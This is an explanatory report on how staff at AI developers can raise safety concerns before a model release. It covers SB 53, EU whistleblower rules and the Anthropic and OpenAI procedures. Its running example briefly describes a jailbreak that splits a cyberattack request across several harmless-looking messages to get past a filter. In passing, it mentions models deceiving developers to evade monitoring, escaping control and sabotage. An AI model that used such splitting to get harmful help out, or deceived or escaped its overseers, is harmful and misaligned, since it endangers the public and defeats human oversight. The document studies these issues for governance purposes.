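# Designing channels for raising safety concerns about AI releases inside developers

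## How a safety concern reaches a release decision

Before AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a new model, their staff test whether it could help someone do serious damage, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. They also test the safeguards: the training that makes the model refuse such requests, and the filters and monitors that should catch what the refusals miss. Several developers have published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards or decisions that follow.

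A handful of executives decide whether to launch a model, under pressure from a planned release date and close competitors. Sometimes a staff member or outside tester thinks they are about to make the wrong decision. A concern channel is any defined route by which that person can tell the developer that a model or its release may be unsafe. The channel may be an anonymous hotline or simply a named officer with an inbox.

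### From the tester to the executive

This section follows one fictional finding to show what a channel has to do. Nine days before a launch, a tester discovers that a filter against cyberattack requests fails six times out of ten when the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a similar hypothetical to argue for new law. In it, evaluators find that a model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks with a bit of coaxing, and a company racing its rivals releases the model behind safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around.

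The tester first tells the test team's lead, who may suspect a fluke or a fault in the test set-up, or may have heard that another team is already fixing the filter. Any of these can be an honest reason not to pursue the concern, but then nobody higher up learns of it. Findings made by hand are easy to lose at this stage. Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose in advance how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach, and a filter can reach its score on single messages but still fail across several. OpenAI also notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one launch to the next and that most launches may need little new stress-testing, so the tester may be reopening a question that colleagues settled for an earlier model.

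If the team lead passes the finding on, someone has to rate how serious it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, lists "employee escalation" as one way a possible safety incident comes to light. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether it counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to tell. Findings get softened at this stage, since "users can get working attack plans out of the model" and "one of several filters degrades in long conversations" may both accurately describe the same test. The rating also rests on guesses about how many users would find the trick and what they would do with it. OpenAI's definition of the gravest risks includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a tester who succeeded in six attempts out of ten can't show that the flaw would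 cause harm on that scale. If a finding gets a middling rating, the developer usually fixes the problem after launch.

The finding then goes to the safety officer or advisory group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body that reviews the evidence and advises leadership. SAG works from a Safeguards Report, which should cover how well each safeguard works and any "notable limitations" of the information. By this stage the finding may be one line among those limitations. SAG can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible, since a narrow fix is often the right one, but it also favours recommendations that fit the release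 schedule.

Who carries the finding from the tester to this group also matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. TNW gave the case for both arrangements. A central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. An owner inside the product team sits next to the engineers who could repair the filter, but works to the same deadline.

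Executives review the concern last and make the final decision. At OpenAI, leadership decides on every SAG recommendation. At Anthropic, the CEO decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who implements the RSP. Somebody has to have the power to accept a risk, and these executives can do so knowingly. It is worse if they accept it based on a summary that reduces the finding to a phrase.

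Boards provide a further check, but at different stages. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on voluntary commitments. Anthropic's executives assess the risks of the company's models in periodic Risk Reports. Normally, only after approving a report do they share it and the staff feedback on it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management with oversight powers. Both bodies must approve beforehand if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, although a markedly more capable model requires a separate analysis. A tester who objects to a particular launch may therefore find no report open for comment.

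Each stage also adds delay. If each of the four takes two days, the executives hear about the filter the day before launch. A retest that would have taken a week at the start, without public attention, would now require publicly postponing the launch. OpenAI gives its employees one way to check on a finding's progress. They may ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, but they have to know they can ask and do so in time.

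### Five routes

When the finding stalls, the tester can pursue it in several ways. Most people begin with ordinary discussion, such as talking to their manager or commenting in the launch meeting. In its current policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that this is often the best way, because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. The people in the launch meeting know what the filter does and may be able to fix it the same afternoon, but they are also responsible for the launch.

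Staff can escalate a concern past that group to a named officer or team whose job includes hearing it, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) at Anthropic or the Compliance team at OpenAI. An officer with enough standing can demand a retest or call the CEO. An officer who also approves launches, as the RSO does, may be hearing a complaint about their own decision.

An anonymous hotline lets the tester report a concern without giving a name, usually through a web form or telephone line that the tester can also use to receive questions. It gives some protection from retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job, pay, standing or access for raising a concern. It is slower than talking, and if only three people know about the filter, the tester is easy to identify.

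Documented dissent is a signed or anonymous objection that goes into the decision file and that someone must answer in writing. It differs from a hotline report mostly in that the executive has the objection in the file while deciding. Anthropic comes fairly close, since its CEO and RSO receive internal feedback together with the Risk Report, but the published procedure doesn't require anyone to reply to that feedback.

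External disclosure means taking the concern outside the company, to a regulator, a legislator, the press or the public. It can work when the company ignores concerns raised internally. It also poses the greatest risk to the tester's career. Nine days before launch, an outsider would have to understand the problem and act very quickly to affect the release.

### Three kinds of concern

How much any of these routes can help the tester depends on what has gone wrong. If the company tells the public that the broken filter passed its tests, it may have broken a law. If staff leave the failure out of the Safeguards Report, they have broken company policy, whatever the law requires. But the report may describe the failure fully, SAG may weigh it, and leadership may still launch because it expects few users to find the trick. In that case everyone has followed the rules, though the tester still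 thinks people will get hurt.

A noncompliance report, which alleges that the developer has broken its own safety framework, is comparatively easy to settle. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who knew the deadline and the completion date could have identified the breach. Anthropic also judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, so breaches that are easy to prove may not be serious.

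Ordinary whistleblowing is least suited to challenging a decision that is lawful but that someone thinks is unsafe, because whistleblower law developed to address wrongdoing. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, the most important protection for staff at the leading AI companies was a California statute that covered only reports of broken laws. They doubted that the employee in their hypothetical would have any legal recourse if fired for telling a government agency about the test results. A year later, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) still described most state laws as limited to legal violations. They wrote that California's newer AI law protects safety disclosures only when they concern catastrophic risks.

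Internal processes have the same bias. An investigator looks for a broken rule and the person who broke it, and this case has neither. The tester wants someone with authority to reconsider, before the release date, a probability on which competent people disagree. Companies also have a fair reason not to open a formal inquiry each time an engineer loses an argument, since staff would soon ignore inquiries. OpenAI asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But nine days before release, a company cannot tell a tester who is right about the filter from one who has merely lost an argument.

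Developers also influence which concerns count as breaches, because they write the frameworks. In the first version of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model's risk level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now explains in its Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate. A launch that would have broken the older commitment could now be a judgment call, and an employee who objected to it would be disagreeing with management rather than reporting a violation.

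### How the channels arose

In that first RSP, of September 2023, Anthropic also promised a channel for this purpose. It created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and committed to setting up a policy for reporting noncompliance by the time it reached ASL-3, its next safety level. The policy was to allow anonymous feedback "with an appropriate reporting chain", but Anthropic did not yet name a recipient. By 2025, a later edition of the RSP allowed staff to notify the RSO anonymously.

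OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. On 17 May, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), Vox reported that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, stood to lose nearly $2 million.

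OpenAI retreated within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised on X and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" in the job, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). He also wrote that he had not known about the equity terms. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox a few days later suggested otherwise, since Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing those terms. On 23 May the company told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". It released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law, so another developer could write the same clause, and the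 threat of a lawsuit might silence people even if the company would lose.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because nobody yet regulated many of the risks they feared. They asked AI companies for four things:

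- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation against critics through their equity or other vested benefits;
- a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- a culture in which staff may also raise such concerns in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential risk information after other processes have failed.

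The last request came with a concession. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, the signatories accepted that staff should try it before going public.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times coverage, and it concerned a release. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of specifics.

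In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who went to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan raised the lifelong non-disparagement clauses in a letter to Altman. OpenAI then published its policy on raising concerns, in a version dated October 2024. *Call on AI Companies*, which urges other developers to publish theirs, attributes OpenAI's decision to public pressure over the clauses.

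The policy partly met the four requests. OpenAI (2024) banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, offered the anonymous line, forbade staff to try to identify those who used it, and confirmed that staff could go to government agencies. The policy did not include an independent expert body or protect people who spoke in public. The company would investigate alleged misconduct, but staff should take concerns about business or policy choices, which expressly included product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject.

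For the tester with the broken filter, those could be the same people who had let the finding drop. The tester could have used the hotline correctly, suffered no retaliation, and still seen the model ship on schedule. Findings do sometimes slow a release. TNW reported that in early August 2026 OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed who made that decision, so outsiders could not tell which route had worked, or whether the finding had needed a special route. Anyone designing a concern channel has to work out how a concern raised through it could change a launch decision.

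## What the law requires of an internal channel

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to run an internal channel for safety concerns. The requirement comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which mostly deals with published safety frameworks and accident reports. The European Union requires an internal channel at almost every sizeable employer, regardless of industry. US federal law doesn't require one for AI safety concerns, though a bill in Congress would protect people who raise them.

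### California's checklist

SB 53 sorts developers by size. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must leave certain staff free to report and tell them so, but only a large one has to run a channel. A compliance officer at a large developer could check the following:

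- "Covered employees" can report to the company anonymously. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as injuries from a stolen model or a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.
- They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules on frameworks, public statements and incident reports. A good-faith belief is enough.
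- Every month the company tells the reporter how the investigation stands and what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses.
- The company gives covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can post a permanent notice in each workplace and send equivalents to new and remote staff, or it can send everyone a written notice each year and collect acknowledgements.
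- No contract or policy stops covered employees from taking these concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem.
- Nobody retaliates against them for doing so, provided they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported.

The company must send monthly updates even to someone it can't identify, so a web form with no way to reply doesn't meet the requirement. Monthly updates may also come too late to inform someone before a launch. The tester in the earlier example was nine days from release, so the model would ship before the first update was due.

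The exception for accused leaders removes the duty to show them the report, but it doesn't forbid the company from doing so. A company that wants staff to report on executives should have its own rule against showing them the reports.

A similar gap can arise from who receives the report. An investigator in human resources may have no authority over the reporter and may not be a covered employee. A report to that investigator could then fall outside the ban on retaliation. The company can close the gap by making catastrophic-risk reports part of the investigator's written duties.

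### What counts as a danger or a violation

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

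That wording may not cover the tester's concern, which is that a broken filter lets a human user get help with a cyberattack. A company lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't apply if a human directs the attack, however much damage follows. The financial damage may also be too small, since the cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. But they would also cripple infrastructure, which might injure enough people to qualify.

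The second ground, a violation of the law, includes a large developer's failure to comply with its own published framework. California law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to do so. Someone reporting noncompliance therefore doesn't have to show that 50 people might die, because the catastrophic threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise applies only to the first ground.

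If staff leave the filter's failure out of an assessment that the framework requires, the tester can report a violation. The tester can also report the company for misleading the public about the filter in a way that bears on catastrophic risk, since SB 53 bans materially false statements about that risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But if everyone follows the framework and leadership launches anyway, the tester can rely only on the first ground. Developers can also narrow the second ground, because they write the frameworks. They must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but they don't need anyone's permission to make it.

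### Remedies and public reporting

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the developer's action, such as a dismissal. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for independent reasons. A judge can temporarily block the action if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other staff from reporting, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

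Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, all of which are typical in whistleblower statutes. Employees can combine SB 53's remedies with those in other California laws, so they are not limited to attorney's fees and an injunction, but the omission leaves more to argue about in court. The law's $1 million penalties apply to its rules on frameworks, statements and incidents, and it sets no comparable fine for a company that runs a poor internal channel or none.

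From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. It leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's confidentiality. Employees' individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The yearly figures cover only reports that reach the Attorney General, so they won't show how many concerns staff raised inside a company or what happened to those concerns.

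### The staff whom SB 53 leaves out

Late amendments removed much of the bill's scope before it passed. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes made in response to opponents. The same changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

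Luskin made the fullest case against the definition of a covered employee, which excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and any employee whose work doesn't directly address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on model speed and notices that someone has switched off a safety filter to save time may well not be covered. Luskin also objected that a concern shouldn't have to end in death or injury before someone can blow the whistle. That reading goes too far, because the statute uses critical safety incidents to define whose job is covered. A covered employee can report a danger that hasn't yet caused any harm.

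The reply to the critics rests on a clause near the end of SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which preserves California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, for employees who are not "covered" and expressly includes their right to report violations of SB 53. Section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of law. Since a large developer must follow its own framework, an accountant who learns that the company skipped a test the framework requires could report it and be protected. Luskin found the clause unclear and read it as an admission that many staff are not covered, but noted that California's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy.

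I find the reply convincing for broken rules.

Section 1102.5 gives less protection to an employee outside the definition who sees a danger that breaks no rule. It gives a contractor none, because it protects only employees. It also doesn't require the company to open its anonymous line to either of them.

Developers can let everyone use an internal channel because reports made through it stay inside the company. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, but this is a reason to limit disclosure outside the company, not internal reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, noted in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI does not restrict which employees may use its channel, although its policy does not explicitly commit to monthly updates or quarterly reports.

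### Europe's deadlines

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than California's law. It requires private employers with 50 or more workers to set up an internal channel, and protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and the staff of subcontractors. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days. It then has at most three months to tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. An impartial person or department must follow up, and the company must keep the reporter's identity confidential. Each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports, so California's law is stricter on that point.

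Reporters may also go straight to a public authority, which has the same three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. If a reporter then suffers harm at work, the Directive presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

The Directive protects people who go public only if they meet one of three conditions. The first is that they have already reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is that they have reasonable grounds to believe the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The third is that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for instance because the authority may be colluding with the company. With nine days left, the tester could realistically rely only on the second condition, and would need solid grounds for thinking that the broken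 filter created an imminent danger.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. The Directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, a limit similar to that in the older American statutes. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Launching with the broken filter might breach that duty, so a European tester can more easily frame a disagreement about safety as a possible violation than a Californian one can. It is uncertain how far this helps staff employed in California by an American parent company, since each member state has written the Directive into its own employment law.

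Developers may sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code deals with staff under the heading of a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, surveying them anonymously on whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, and acting on reports. They also include telling staff each year about the company's whistleblower policy, if it has one, and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks. These measures come closer than any statute to addressing a lawful but unwise launch. However, the code lists them as possible signs of a good culture, joined by "and/or", so a signatory doesn't have to adopt every one.

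### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, has no whistleblower section. Staff there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers private employers generally. It protects people, including former employees and individual contractors, who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among the states.

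Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A compliance officer would need to check the enacted text of SB 315, Illinois's frontier AI law, to see whether it adds whistleblower duties, because it may not match California's law. Neither California's nor Illinois's general whistleblower law requires a company to run an AI safety channel.

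### *Digital Realty v. Somers* and the federal bill

Under federal law, an employee who reports only inside the company can have less protection than one who reports to the government. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him before he reported them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act's protection from retaliation did not cover him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects some internal reports about fraud at public companies, but it gives employees less time to file a complaint and does not provide the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank.

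Few AI safety concerns involve securities law, so the ruling seldom decides such a case directly. It is more useful as a warning to drafters that a law protecting reports to a regulator may not protect the same report to a manager. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal whistleblowers are therefore the group that most needs protection, though the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people may simply report internally first.

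The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, avoids the problem by naming internal recipients. It would protect reports to a supervisor or anyone else in the company whom the reporter reasonably believes can investigate or act, and to regulators and members of Congress. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model, violations of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The last ground fits the tester well, because the finding is specific and the complaint is that the company knows about it and is launching anyway.

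Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensatory damages, and no contract could waive them or force the case into arbitration first. But the bill does not protect disclosures to the media, and Bullock and Arnold expect it wouldn't cover highly speculative fears either. The bill also imposes no affirmative obligations on companies, which they count as a virtue, so a developer could comply without having any concern channel.

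The bill has wide support but has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in favour of it to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear how they would approach AI.

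Congress could also weaken the state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A developer that builds its channel only to satisfy California law could find that the requirement has been suspended.

### One concern, three people

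The table sets out the duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | What the internal channel must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the gravest risks | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | At large developers: take anonymous reports, update the reporter monthly, inform officers and directors quarterly |
| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violations of law | No channel duty |
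| EU Directive with the AI Act | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Acknowledge within seven days; give feedback within three more months |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | People who give authorities information from their work for a signatory | Systemic risks | No fixed procedure; examples include surveys, yearly information and action on reports |
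| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | No channel duty, and none in RAISE as signed |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | No channel duty; check SB 315 separately |
| US, Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | No channel duty |
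| US, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill only) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses; violations of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No channel duty |

Suppose three people know about the broken filter and all think the launch should wait. The first is an engineer on the safeguards team in San Francisco, who is probably a covered employee. The engineer can use the anonymous line and is entitled to monthly updates. The report will have a stronger legal basis if it describes the danger and also names a step in the framework that the company skipped, because the cyberattack may not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. A colleague with the same job in Dublin would get an acknowledgement within a week and could argue that the launch breaches the AI Act.

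The second is a contractor who ran the same tests in the same San Francisco office. SB 53 gives this person neither a right to use the line nor protection if the developer ends the contract. A contractor working in New York could rely on section 740, and one in Dublin on the Directive. In California the contractor depends mostly on what the company promises in its policy and the contract, so a developer that wants to hear from its contractors has to cover them in those documents.

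The third person left the company last month. SB 53 refers to "an employee" without mentioning former ones, so it is doubtful that this person has a right to use the internal line. The state's whistleblower hotline, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, takes calls from "persons" with information about possible violations, which would include someone who has left. The exit agreement could be the larger obstacle. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making protected reports, and that ban plausibly applies to an agreement signed before the last day of work. The federal bill would explicitly cover former employees and make any waiver of their right to report unenforceable.

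## The published processes at Anthropic and OpenAI, from report to closure

A developer can promise its staff more than the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published enough about their channels for an outsider to follow a report from start to finish, and the two processes differ considerably. Suppose first that the tester with the broken filter works at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's noncompliance line

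Anthropic published its policy on reporting noncompliance in December 2025, as James Ball first reported in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handled illegal conduct and other wrongdoing under separate, unpublished policies. AIWI also credited Anthropic with publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because SB 53's requirement for an internal channel took effect two weeks later.

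The narrow scope is the tester's first problem. Version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July 2026, lists four dangers for which Anthropic plans safeguards: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks by users are not on the list, so launching with a filter that fails to stop them wouldn't obviously break the RSP, even though the failure may be serious.

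In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes two other channels. Staff can raise an emergency alert about incidents that may involve harmful use of the company's services, and they can suggest safety improvements in a general forum. Nobody has misused the unreleased model yet, so of the two, the tester can use only the forum. Anthropic's description of the forum includes no deadline and no duty to reply.

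The tester can take the report much further if the broken filter guards against biological weapons, because Anthropic plans to keep those filters at least as robust as the first set it introduced. The tester can compare the new filter with the old one and allege a breach if the new one is weaker.

The tester may start with an informal inquiry. Anthropic revised its noncompliance policy in February 2026 to let employees make such inquiries about possible violations, and it posted the revision publicly on 24 March. An inquiry suits someone who isn't sure whether the RSP covers a problem, because a colleague who knows the policy might settle the question quickly. However, the RSP's duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the Board apply to reports, and an inquiry may trigger none of them. With nine days left, the tester would do better to file a report straight away.

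Anthropic staff can file a report under their own name or anonymously. When AIWI read the December policy, anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a commercial reporting platform, and the default recipient of reports was the RSO, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. In the RSP, Anthropic now promises staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

Under the December policy, a report about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the RSP has required that at least one recipient of such a report be a member of the Board. Version 3.4 repeats the rule word for word. Anthropic describes its revised noncompliance policy as aligned with version 3.0, so the policy presumably included this rule before version 3.4 was released. An executive who also sits on the Board would satisfy the rule, so an employee reporting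 the RSO still has reason to check which director the policy names.

Anthropic then promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is right, and document both the report and the findings. The RSP sets no deadline for this and contains no promise to tell the reporter the result. A covered employee could claim monthly updates under SB 53, but only if the report also falls under that law, and a breach of the RSP may not. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and says in a footnote that it handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. A tester who wants the law's protection should therefore check whether the problem also breaches the compliance framework.

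The Board receives a quarterly update on reports of noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. Anthropic tells it promptly about a report only after substantiating the report and finding a material safety risk. Anthropic may then also tell the public, but it doesn't have to. The directors could learn about the filter's failure up to three months after the tester reported it, unless the investigator confirms it within days. Rerunning the test might take only an afternoon, but deciding whether the risk is material would probably take longer.

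### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. It lists "inadequate mitigations" as one example, so a concern about the cyberattack filter clearly qualifies. OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently from misconduct, and the tester's finding is a safety concern.

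OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. An investigator collects documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or company policy. The investigator then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may notify its Audit Committee. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days and hears when the case closes. In some cases, such as those about retaliation or harassment, OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case ends.

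None of these deadlines applies to an AI safety concern. The Compliance team reviews the concern with subject-matter experts, and OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with sufficient information. If so, Compliance can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and take no further action. If not, it can take the matter to senior leadership, SAG or the Board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate" and tells anonymous reporters when the review has ended.

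This is a better question for a disputed launch than whether someone broke a rule. The tester doesn't have to accuse anybody or prove that the filter will cause a disaster. Suppose a colleague had summarized "fails six times out of ten" as "degrades in long conversations" before the finding reached SAG. Compliance could discover that SAG never saw the failure rate and send it to them the same day. A formal investigation would be slower and would put the colleague under suspicion for what may have been an honest summary.

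The review is much weaker if SAG saw the number and leadership accepted the risk, because the right people decided with sufficient information and Compliance has no reason to continue. The policy also doesn't pause a launch while Compliance reviews a concern, and the experts it consults may again be the people who didn't pursue the finding.

OpenAI's division between the two tracks is awkward because it depends on intent. OpenAI treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct but lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an AI safety concern. A team that skips a required test could therefore face an investigation if it did so deliberately, but gets a review if it forgot. There is a decent reason for this, since people admit honest mistakes more readily if nobody treats them as offences. But a tester who finds a test missing seldom knows why, and finding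 out would require an investigation, which OpenAI reserves for cases where someone already suspects a deliberate violation.

OpenAI asks staff to report possible misconduct even when they aren't sure it qualifies, so the tester can say that the omission may have been deliberate if there are grounds for thinking so. OpenAI also counts violations of law as misconduct, even unintentional ones. If the missing test is part of the framework that OpenAI must follow under SB 53, the tester should name the law in the report. That gives Compliance a reason to open an investigation, which comes with an acknowledgement and a 30-day update.

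| Stage | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Possible breaches of the RSP | Breaches of law or company policy; breaches of AI safety policies if intentional | Any good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's technology |
| Who receives it | The RSO or another executive; a Board member if it is about the RSO | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the Integrity Line and others | Colleagues in ordinary discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
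| Deadlines for replies | None in the RSP | Acknowledgement in two business days; update within 30 days | None |
| What the company does | Investigates and documents its findings | Investigates whether anyone broke a rule | Reviews whether the right people had enough information |
| When directors hear | Quarterly; promptly if substantiated and material | Possibly, through the Audit Committee | If Compliance escalates it to the Safety and Security Committee |
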